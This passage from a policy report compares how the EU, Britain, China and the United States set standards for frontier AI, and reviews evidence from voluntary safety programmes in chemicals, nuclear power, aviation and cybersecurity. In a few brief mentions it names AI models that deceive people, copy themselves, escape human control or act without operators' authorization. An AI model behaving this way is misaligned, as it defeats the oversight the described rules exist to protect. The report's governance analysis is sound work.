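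The drafting still included a public enquiry, and the small group had to present its work to the larger working groups. But the shortcut removed a protection that matters most when a standard has legal effect. Someone had already complained about JTC 21's transparency and mix of experts to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, as the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports.

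Article 41 of the act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards organizations refuse its request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate, and no suitable standard is likely to appear within a reasonable time. These specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, but a company that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. This makes them somewhat closer to regulation than harmonised standards are.

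The Commission had apparently not used this power for AI by the summer of 2026. Instead, EU lawmakers postponed the obligations through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Its preamble lists the missing standards and specifications and the late appointment of national authorities among the reasons. The law delayed the rules on hiring and credit systems by 16 months.

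The act did not make those rules depend on finished standards. Companies could have interpreted the requirements themselves, at greater cost and with more risk of being wrong. Even so, delays in a private committee helped postpone the law, and the people the law was meant to protect had no say in the committee's timetable. In October the Commission proposed a general reform to cut the average time for producing a European standard from six years to four, with clearer deadlines and clearer rules on common specifications, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

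### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The delay had little effect on frontier developers, because the act treats general-purpose models separately from high-risk systems. A company that builds a CV-sorting tool on a large language model has to meet the high-risk rules, while the company that trained the model has to meet the rules for general-purpose models in Chapter V.

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it and have a copyright policy, with some exceptions for open models. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the frontier models. Their providers must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of California's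 threshold.

No harmonised standard covers these duties, so the act provides for a code of practice under Article 56. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from companies, researchers and civil society, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security; the last applies only to models with systemic risk. Under Articles 53 and 55, a provider can rely on the code to show compliance until a harmonised standard appears. A provider that does not sign must show that it complies in some other adequate way.

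The code gives less protection than a standard because it carries no presumption of conformity. In the Digital Omnibus, lawmakers described codes as having "limited legal effect". They also removed the Commission's power to approve a code formally and make it valid throughout the EU. The Commission now only publishes its assessment of whether a code is adequate.

About two dozen companies signed the code in the summer of 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. No leading Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. Meta and the Chinese companies still have to obey the act if they offer their models in the EU.

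### What the safety chapter requires

The safety and security chapter turns the frontier safety framework from a voluntary policy into a way of meeting a legal duty. A signatory writes a framework and gives it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The signatory must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for others.

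For each risk, the signatory defines measurable tiers, normally by what the model can do, and decides in advance which tier is acceptable. It then tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and adds a safety margin for uncertainty. If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory must not release the model, and it may have to stop developing or using it until safeguards reduce the risk.

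Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe or they cannot find qualified ones. They send the AI Office a report on each model when they release it. They have two days to report a model's involvement in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights.

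Some of these requirements fill gaps that researchers found in the companies' own frameworks, especially in estimating the likelihood and severity of risks and setting conditions for outside testing. Another gap was the lack of clear responsibility for risk. The chapter's eighth commitment requires a company to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work of managing it, and providing assurance that this work is sound. The company must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The wording was unclear enough that the European Commission published a separate legal analysis with a checklist, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

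The chapter still lets each company set its own limit on acceptable risk, as NIST's framework does, but here a public authority can examine the reasoning behind the limit and reject it.

### Enforcement by the AI Office

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents from a provider, test a model itself or hire experts to do so, and require the provider to reduce a risk. In the most serious cases the Commission can restrict a model or order the provider to withdraw it from the EU market. It can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €300 million, compared with California's limit of $1 million per violation. The developer can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until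 August 2027 to comply.

The Digital Omnibus extended the AI Office's role from models to some of the products built on them. If the same corporate group makes both a model and a chatbot that uses it, the office generally supervises the chatbot instead of a national authority doing so. The office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover if, for instance, the company refuses an inspection.

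The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), three weeks after its powers took effect. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, it had previously relied on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions fail. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It does not appear to have fined any model provider yet, so nobody knows how strictly it will interpret the code.

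A developer doesn't need the AI Office's permission to release a model, so the EU's binding law gave EU officials less control over the timing of releases in 2026 than the White House had through its nominally voluntary requests. But European developers can read the rules, and they know which court to go to if they think officials have misapplied them.

By October 2026, the Commission had not requested a standard for general-purpose models to replace the code. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported that the Commission wanted to see how the code worked first, and that companies might lack the legal certainty of a standard until at least 2030. Waiting seems right while tests for dangerous capabilities are unsettled, because developers who followed a harmonised standard would be presumed to comply with the law even if its tests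 were poor. In the meantime, the Commission can judge developers' methods case by case, if it has enough staff with the expertise to do so.

### BSI and the AI Security Institute

The British Standards Institution (BSI), founded in 1901, is a private company with a royal charter, and the government recognizes it as the national standards body. BSI holds Britain's seat in ISO, and its AI committee decides the British position on SC 42's drafts, as the INCITS committee does for the United States. BSI publishes international AI standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, as British Standards, and a separate division sells certification.

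BSI also remained a member of CEN and CENELEC after Britain left the EU, so British experts can help write standards for the AI Act. But under a 2022 change to EU law, only national bodies from the EU and the wider European Economic Area make the final decisions on standards the Commission has requested. A British company selling hiring software in France will still have to meet the act's requirements.

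British ministers can "designate" a standard for products such as toys and machinery. Products that meet the standard are then presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers, much as in the EU. Britain does not appear to have passed a law on frontier AI, so there are no legal requirements for a designated standard to cover, and BSI's AI standards depend on customers, contracts and the courts for their force.

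The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the government's science and technology department, tests frontier models, usually by agreement with their developers. It cannot fine a developer or block a release. It doesn't write British Standards, and it has no procedure for turning its methods into a consensus standard. BSI has procedures for reaching agreement but lacks a laboratory like AISI's for testing frontier models. No formal rule seems to require either body to use the other's work. The practices that AISI began developing with companies in October 2026 could become a draft for BSI to take to SC 42, much as NIST offers zero drafts to INCITS.

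The British government has already taken a similar route with the cybersecurity of AI, though without BSI in the lead. It published a voluntary code of practice in January 2025 and took it to ETSI, the European standards organization for telecommunications, which published a technical specification based on it three months later. A technical specification needs less agreement than a full European standard, the government brought a nearly finished text, and security experts already agreed on much of the subject. Tests for biological or cyber capabilities would probably take longer to standardize.

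### Mandatory and recommended standards in China

China's Standardization Law separates mandatory national standards, marked GB, from recommended ones, marked GB/T. A company cannot lawfully make, import or sell a product that fails a mandatory standard. Recommended standards are formally voluntary, but the government encourages companies to use them, and a regulator or a contract can require them.

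TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, is China's most important standards committee for AI safety. Companies, universities and state research institutes take part in its working groups. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates online content and generative AI, has a leading role in overseeing the committee, so it can shape the text of a standard before applying it.

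One mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, specifies how companies must label AI-generated content, with both visible marks and hidden data in the file. It took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a regulation that requires the labels.

Under Chinese rules that took effect in August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must assess the service and register it with the regulator before offering it to the public. The rules did not explain in detail how to do the assessment. TC260 explained this in February 2024 in TC260-003, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which was less formal than a national standard but has had the greatest effect on chatbots. TC260 later developed it into a recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025.

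TC260-003 sets numerical requirements of the kind that NIST left out of its framework. A company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, such as content that threatens state power, ethnic discrimination and violations of privacy. A tester draws at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. In separate tests, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses almost everything.

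A company could in theory use another method, but officials expect an assessment that follows the document when a company registers, so ignoring it could keep a service off the market. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that officials also put questions to the models themselves. By March 2025 the regulator had registered 346 services. The arrangement shows that regulators can apply numerical tests to language models at scale, but not that the tests make the models safe in the sense that matters for frontier AI. Many of the tests measure obedience to political censorship, the company writes its own questions, and a 90% pass mark would be far too low for requests for help with a biological weapon.

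TC260-003 mentions those dangers only briefly. It tells companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to the use of models for malware or for biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no test for any of these risks. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, updated in September 2025, discusses loss of control and weapons in more detail, but it is guidance. China does not appear to have a finished national standard devoted to frontier risk.

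### Comparison with the United States

The four systems differ more in who starts work on a standard and what happens if a company ignores it than in how experts write it.

| | Who asks for a standard | Who writes it | What happens to a company that ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Usually the members of a standards body; NIST can offer a draft | Committees such as the one at INCITS | Nothing, unless a law, contract or court attaches a consequence |
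| European Union | The Commission, for harmonised standards | JTC 21; independent experts wrote the code for general-purpose models | It must prove compliance another way, and faces fines if it breaks the act |
| Britain | BSI's committees and members, or the government | BSI's committees, often through ISO and IEC | Nothing, unless a contract or court attaches a consequence |
| China | Government bodies and committee members, under state supervision | TC260's working groups | It cannot lawfully sell the product if the standard is mandatory; if it is recommended, the company may fail to register its service |

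Of the four arrangements, only the European one lets a company openly reject an AI standard, defend a better method before a regulator and appeal to a court over a fine. This is valuable while the science is unsettled, because a developer with a more demanding test doesn't have to wait for a committee to adopt it. It also requires a regulator that can judge whether a company's method is better or just more convenient.

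That expertise is scarce. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI, using public information up to 31 August 2026. The report, written for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, had contributors from Chinese AI companies, BSI and Western universities. Most countries had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and checking compliance. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses.

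## What voluntary standards achieved in other industries

Standards for frontier AI are too new to have a record of results, so the best evidence comes from industries that have used voluntary standards for decades. Results in those industries vary widely. One workplace safety certificate reduced injuries by about a fifth, while members of the chemical industry's best-known programme polluted more than comparable companies outside it.

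### Selection bias

A simple comparison of certified and uncertified companies is usually misleading, because companies choose whether to certify. Suppose that of 200 factories of the same size, 100 are careful and have four injuries a year each, and 100 are careless and have eight. If 60 careful factories and 20 careless ones obtain a safety certificate that has no effect on injuries, the certified factories will average five injuries a year and the others about 6.7. The certificate will therefore appear to reduce injuries by 25%.

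The bias can also make a useful programme look worthless if the dirtiest companies join because they most need the good publicity.

Matching and difference-in-differences reduce the problem. But researchers can match companies only on what someone has measured, and there is rarely data on how seriously a manager takes safety.

Another method uses an instrumental variable, something that makes a company more likely to join but does not otherwise affect the result. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early draft of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's study of the chemical industry, gives Dow Chemical as an example. If local politics forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining an industry programme becomes cheaper for the whole company, and membership also covers its plant in Louisiana. Pressure in New Jersey should not by itself change pollution in Louisiana, so any change there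 probably comes from the programme. The method fails if what Dow learns in New Jersey also makes it cheaper to clean up the Louisiana plant.

### Responsible Care and pollution

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry, because most of the public did not distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the main American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, required all its members to adopt a programme called Responsible Care.

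The programme had much in common with today's AI management standards. It listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on emissions. Each company chose its own targets and assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the programme, but it expelled nobody in the first decade.

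In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) compared members of the chemical industry's voluntary programme with non-members, using data on 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They took the emissions of 246 chemicals that facilities must report to the Environmental Protection Agency, weighted them by toxicity, and calculated whether each facility polluted more than others of its size in the same line of business. Members polluted more than their peers when the programme began, and they improved no faster afterwards. In one analysis they improved more slowly. In another, which compared each company with itself over time, the difference was not statistically significant, but that analysis relied only on the few companies that joined or left.

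Toxic emissions fell by nearly half across the whole industry over the period, so Responsible Care would have looked like a great success without a comparison between members and non-members.

A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), dealt better with selection by applying the instrumental variable method to 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Members' plants emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution at the average plant was falling by about 4% a year, so membership offset nearly four years of that decline. The exact figure is uncertain, but the finding that members did not pollute less is more secure. In the early draft, which covered fewer plants, the increase in air pollution per employee was only 7% to 9% and appeared in only some versions of the analysis.

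King and Lenox suggest that joining an environmental programme could make a company dirtier because membership worked as a kind of insurance. A company could point to its membership after an accident or in a lawsuit, and outsiders found it harder to tell good members from bad ones, so a bad one had less reason to spend money on improvement.

In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King (2008) found evidence that fits this explanation. After Bhopal, an accident at one chemical company harmed other companies in the industry more than before, but this spillover shrank once Responsible Care existed. The programme seems to have done more to protect its members' reputations than to clean up their plants.

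### Accidents, and the arrival of outside auditors

The programme had better results on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years, 1988 to 2001. They estimated, using an instrumental variable, that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%. Their estimate using matching was only 0.66, which would be a reduction of about 15% from the same starting point. Both methods found that membership reduced accidents, but the estimates differ too much for anyone to rely on the larger one.

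A likely reason for the difference between accidents and pollution is who suffers the damage. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people.

Critics blamed the programme's failures on the lack of outside checks. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes how a campaign group telephoned 192 member facilities in 1992 and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only about one facility in ten answered them all. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996, but when the group repeated the test in 1998, only a quarter of facilities were willing and able to share the required information.

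From 2005 the association required every member to be certified by an independent auditor. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with other companies before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no detectable average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) covered 1,136 facilities over the same period and found no detectable average effect on accidents.

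The requirement may have had some effect that neither study detected. Accidents are so rare that a small improvement could be hard to see, and the association had approved the requirement in 2002, so some members may have improved before the auditors arrived. Still, these results are more relevant to AI than most. The association required certification of all its members, including those that would never have volunteered, so the results are a better test of outside auditing than a comparison of companies that sought a certificate with those that did not. The auditors were also certifying a management system, as auditors for ISO/IEC 42001 do.

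### Certified management systems

ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management, has a more encouraging record. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it specifies processes and leaves each organization to set its own targets. *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) examined more than 3,000 American facilities that the Clean Air Act treats as major sources of pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after the researchers controlled for past emissions and for the decision to certify. Other studies of the standard have found mixed results.

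A companion study, *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005), measured how long facilities spent in breach of clean air rules in 2000 and 2001. Only 151 of the 3,709 facilities had a certificate. Potoski and Prakash estimated that certification reduced time in breach by about 25 days a year. They suspect that the outside audit discouraged deliberate violations, while the management system caught those that came from ignorance, such as a manager not knowing what a permit required.

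That estimate depends heavily on the correction for selection. On average, certified facilities were in breach 11.4% of the time and uncertified ones 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year. The rest of the 25 days comes from the statistical model, so a reader who distrusts the model has little evidence of an effect. The correction may well be right, because facilities with middling records were the most likely to certify, and the result held up under several other methods. Potoski and Prakash also explicitly do not claim that the standard would work if the mandatory rules behind it were weaker.

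ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, had little effect on safety. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) compared adopters with similar companies in a sample of nearly 1,000 Californian businesses. In the working paper version, they reported that injury rates fell slightly at adopters but total injury costs did not. Adopters were much less likely to go out of business and grew faster, which suggests that some may simply have had better managers. The weak result for injuries is unsurprising, since ISO 9001 covers product quality rather than worker safety.

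The strongest evidence in favour of a process standard concerns OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety standard that ISO 45001 has since replaced. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with federal injury data for American workplaces. Workplaces that were already safer were more likely to certify, so the researchers matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how each group changed. They estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%, and those that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%.

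There are two reasons to be cautious about the 20% reduction. A company may certify just when a new manager has decided to take safety seriously, and matching companies on their past records would not account for that. Federal injury data also come from employers' own records, and a new management system might change how they record injuries. Even so, the reduction is large for a standard that sets no limit on injuries.

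Researchers know less about which parts of these systems improve safety. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau reviewed 19 studies that used objective measures such as accidents. Several found significantly lower accident rates at organizations with certified safety management systems, but findings differed across the studies on which components mattered most. A committee drafting an AI standard therefore cannot tell from this evidence which clauses to copy.

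Regulation should be judged by the same kind of evidence. *A Behavioral Approach to Compliance* (1989) used data on 6,842 manufacturing plants from 1979 to 1985 to estimate the effect of federal workplace safety inspections. A 10% increase in inspections that led to penalties predicted 2% fewer accidents. This figure can't be compared directly with the 20% for OHSAS 18001, because it is for a small increase in enforcement, while the 20% is for a whole management system. The certified workplaces were also subject to federal inspection, so their improvement was in addition to whatever the law had already achieved.

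### Nuclear power and aviation

Nuclear power is the usual example of successful self-regulation. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff borrowed from other utilities to watch the operators at work and grade the plant. The grades are confidential, but the utilities' chief executives hear them at a closed meeting, and the industry's insurer uses them in setting premiums. The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by 2000.

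INPO had a powerful regulator behind it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses every reactor, stations inspectors at the plants and can order a shutdown. Joseph Rees, who wrote a detailed study of INPO, called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO twice showed the NRC an assessment it had made of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered the plant to close.

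Nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every American nuclear utility joined, so there is no comparison group, and the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident. Researchers would have the same problem evaluating a frontier AI standard that every developer adopted at the same time.

In aviation, the regulator takes part directly in voluntary safety work. The Federal Aviation Administration and the airline industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in the late 1990s to reduce the rate of fatal accidents by 80% in ten years. The team studied past crashes and data from routine flights, chose the most promising remedies and asked its members to adopt them. It later reported that the risk of death on American commercial flights had fallen by 83% between 1998 and 2008.

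Here too, the effects of voluntary and compulsory measures are hard to separate. Some airlines began installing improved systems to warn pilots of high ground ahead before any rule required them. The FAA issued such a rule in 2000. Newer aircraft and better training probably helped as well.

The FAA also made it safer to admit mistakes. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report errors to a system run by NASA, which removes their names. The FAA generally does not penalize a pilot for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The reports give safety researchers many near misses to study. NASA's role matters because pilots might not have confided in the FAA, which could take away their licences.

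*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws eight lessons from these two industries, using incident statistics, case histories and expert assessments. It concludes that voluntary initiatives can play an important part in governing frontier AI, and it addresses two of its seven recommendations to national regulators. Voluntary bodies had been central to improving safety in both industries, so studying them is a good way to learn how such efforts succeed but cannot show how often similar ones fail. The comparison should also include Responsible Care.

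### Boilers and basic cybersecurity

Some voluntary standards succeeded after governments made them compulsory. In 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people. Massachusetts passed a boiler safety law two years later, and other states began writing their own rules, so a boiler that was legal in one state could be illegal in another. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a professional body, published a single code in 1915. ASME had no power to enforce it, but states and cities adopted it into law over the following decades, and government and insurance inspectors checked the boilers.

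Boiler explosions became much rarer even as engineers raised steam pressures. The code probably explains much of the decline, but better steel, welding and the spread of electric motors also contributed, and the usual account relies on national totals without a comparison group. Boilers also had a safe overload test, which AI models lack. An inspector could fill a boiler with cold water and raise the pressure to one and a half times its working limit, and a boiler that failed would leak without killing anyone.

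Cyber Essentials, which the British government launched in 2014, is a more recent example and closer to AI. It covers five basic protections against common internet attacks, including using firewalls, controlling user accounts and installing security updates promptly. An organization can answer a questionnaire that a certifier reviews or, for the higher level, have an assessor test its systems. The government requires certification for some of its contracts, and many small organizations receive cyber insurance with their certificate.

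The British government reports that organizations with the Cyber Essentials controls make 92% fewer insurance claims, but organizations that choose to certify are probably more careful about security anyway. The wealth management company St. James's Place offers a somewhat better test because it required all the firms in its network to obtain the higher certificate, including those that would not have volunteered. It reported about 80% fewer security incidents, but this is a before-and-after comparison at one company, with no similar network to show what would have happened without the requirement.

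Cyber Essentials suits its purpose because much everyday cybercrime exploits known weaknesses that organizations have not fixed. It was not designed to stop a determined foreign intelligence service from stealing the weights of a frontier model.

### The conditions for success, and frontier AI

In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King, who worked on the first pollution study, later listed what effective programmes have in common. They face a threat from regulators or pressure from campaign groups, evaluate compliance clearly and impartially, often using third parties, and have a forum for revising the rules. The table compares the conditions that recur in these industries with the position of frontier AI.

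| Condition | Other industries | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | INPO, ISO 14001 and OHSAS 18001 had it; Responsible Care added it without a measurable gain | Partial: auditors certify management processes, and some outsiders test models |
| Sanctions | INPO's grades affected insurance premiums; Responsible Care expelled nobody in its first decade | Fines in the EU and some American states, but none for abandoning a voluntary standard |
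| Frequent, observable failures | Injuries, reactor shutdowns and failed boiler tests | Weak: incident reporting is new, and there is no agreed warning sign of catastrophe |
| Shared reputation | Bhopal and Three Mile Island damaged whole industries | Probably present, but competition works against it |
| Regulator in reserve | The NRC, the FAA and state boiler inspectors | Present in the EU; improvised in the United States |

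Outside audits seem to work best when auditors examine something close to the source of danger. INPO's teams include people who have run reactors, and they observe work in the control room as well as reading the procedures. The nearest equivalent in AI is a team of biologists or hackers with full access to an unreleased model. Government testing centres do some of this work, and the EU's code of practice requires independent evaluators in many cases, but no certificate yet depends on such testing.

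Another difference is who suffers when something goes wrong. If a thief copies a developer's model weights, the developer loses its most valuable asset, so it has good reason to follow a security standard even without an inspector. But if a criminal uses the model to attack a hospital, patients suffer most of the harm. The record of Responsible Care suggests that a voluntary standard would do more to prevent the theft than the attack.

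The dozen or so frontier AI developers can watch one another much more easily than 1,500 chemical companies could. A disaster at one developer would probably bring stricter rules for all, which gives each a reason to care about its rivals' safety. American nuclear utilities were in a similar position, but most of them had local monopolies when they founded INPO, so a utility could share a safety lesson without losing customers to its neighbour. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers, and describing a new safeguard may reveal something about the model it protects.

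The missing regulator is a more serious problem in the United States. All the successful schemes here operated alongside mandatory rules, so they provide no evidence about what a voluntary standard achieves without them. Such rules are not enough to make a scheme work, since Responsible Care's members were subject to federal pollution law throughout. INPO stood out because it could take a bad assessment to the NRC, which had the power to act on it. An American auditor who found that a developer had skipped a dangerous-capability test would have no comparable agency to tell. The Commerce Department showed in June 2026 that it could force a model off the market, but it did not tie that action to any standard, so a developer could not protect itself by following one. The European AI Office, which can fine a developer or restrict its model, comes closer to the NRC's role.

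Frontier AI developers also have little accident data to learn from, because they are few and the worst harms are rare. American nuclear reactors, by contrast, have operated for more than 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island.

Nuclear engineers could assess safety without waiting for meltdowns by counting unplanned shutdowns and tracing how a small fault might grow into a serious one. AI developers could likewise count frequent events, such as successful attacks on their safeguards or harmful actions a model took without its operators' authorization. But while nuclear engineers know in detail how a stuck valve can damage a reactor core, nobody has yet shown how closely counts of these AI events track the risk of an AI catastrophe.

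## Arguments for relying on standards and for relying on regulation

The voluntary schemes that succeeded in other industries all had mandatory rules alongside them, so their record does not settle who should write the rules for frontier AI. Some legal scholars, along with ANSI, want to rely mainly on private standards. Several heads of AI companies now ask for binding duties. A group of policy researchers wants duties set by law, with standards supplying the detail.

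### Private standards as the second-best choice

Mueller and Yoo (2025) make the fullest case for private standards in *Taking Standards Seriously*, an article in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*. An ideal system would be democratic, expert, quick to adapt and cheap to enforce, but these qualities conflict, because the procedures that make a rule democratic also slow it down. Rejecting a real institution because it falls short of an unattainable one is what the economist Harold Demsetz called the nirvana fallacy. Mueller and Yoo therefore compare standards with regulation as it works in practice, and think standards are the better "second-best" choice on four dimensions.

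One argument for relying on standards concerns governance architecture, meaning who chooses the rule. If a government mandates a flawed specification, every company has to use it, whereas companies can choose between rival private standards. In the 1990s the US government promoted the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that gave law enforcement a way to read messages. A researcher found serious flaws in it, but the damage was small because few companies had adopted it. Wi-Fi became the usual way to connect devices to a local network because it was faster and had a longer range than Bluetooth, which many people had expected to fill that role. Under a system of private standards, the government would still punish companies that falsely claimed to follow one.

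Mueller and Yoo concede that companies may ignore a standard that costs money without improving the product, or take their work to the most lenient standards body. They reply that the threat of regulation, lawsuits and public criticism would discourage this. But the Wi-Fi example does not carry over well to frontier risk, because competition between standards rewards the qualities that customers can see. A buyer notices a slow connection within minutes, but a hospital that buys an AI model has no way of noticing that the same model would help a stranger make a virus.

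Supporters of standards bodies argue that developers know the most about the technology and are more likely to follow rules they helped to write, while members from outside industry make the result more legitimate. They accept that large companies can use their knowledge and staff to shape a standard in their own favour, but say that companies can influence regulators too. They cite a finding that industry groups had 170 times as many informal contacts with the Environmental Protection Agency as public interest groups did. They add that chipmakers, cloud providers and model developers want different things, so no single group easily dominates. These companies' interests do differ on many technical questions, but all of them would stand to lose sales from a rule that delayed the release of new models.

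The agility argument for standards is that officials take years to make a rule and hear about advances late. European officials spent more than a year drafting the AI Act on the assumption that each system would have a particular use, and had to rework it after ChatGPT appeared. Standards committee members build the technology, so it is less likely to surprise them. Mueller and Yoo admit that a rushed committee may standardize unproven methods or shut out small organizations that cannot respond in time. The speed advantage is also smaller than they suggest, since consensus standards usually take years too.

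Mueller and Yoo's last dimension is scale. A law normally applies only within its own jurisdiction, but companies anywhere can adopt the same standard and build one system instead of several. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that a treaty harmonizing national rules would arguably work better, but they think such a treaty is unlikely because talks on privacy and data have repeatedly stalled. They also concede that AI needs global uniformity less than the internet did, and that rival governments will try to influence the standards committees.

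In a March 2025 submission on the White House's AI Action Plan, ANSI (2025) similarly recommended giving priority to standards led by the private sector, with the government participating as one of many stakeholders. It described AI models as "moving targets" that need continuous monitoring, and wanted standards to cover testing, security and even "acceptable risks". ANSI coordinates the system it was recommending. It did not explain what should happen if a frontier developer declined to follow a standard.

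### Binding duties and the power to stop a release

The case for mandatory audits before deployment has three premises: much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who never dealt with the developer, only the developer sees the test results, and some harm cannot be undone, particularly after others have downloaded the model. If all three are true, an audit after release comes too late, and voluntary audits will miss the developers that most need them.

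American drug law changed for similar reasons. In 1937 a company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and about 100 people died. No law had required the company to test it for safety. The following year Congress made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If officials did not object within 60 days, the company could generally begin selling it.

The most detailed recent proposal for frontier AI comes from the head of a company it would bind. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible federal law based on five principles. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them:

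- Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or deployed one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine each model for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, an internal deployment or a training run.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with "roughly employee-like access".
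- A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own capabilities without human involvement. For example, developers might have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build its successor.
- The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) puts the suggested wait at 60 to 90 days. Amodei wants "a well-defined administrative process" for decisions to block a model. Anthropic has an obvious reason to ask for one, because in June it withdrew two models under export controls that followed no published test.

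Other developers have moved in the same direction. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each limit. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that six AI companies had signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. VandeHei and Allen wrote that no new law had followed by early December.

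Federal regulation may not come soon. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the administration to veto any AI regulation that Congress passed. For now, the practical alternative to a voluntary standard may be state law rather than the federal regime that Amodei describes, so Mueller and Yoo's advice to compare real institutions applies here too.

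### Is it regulatory capture?

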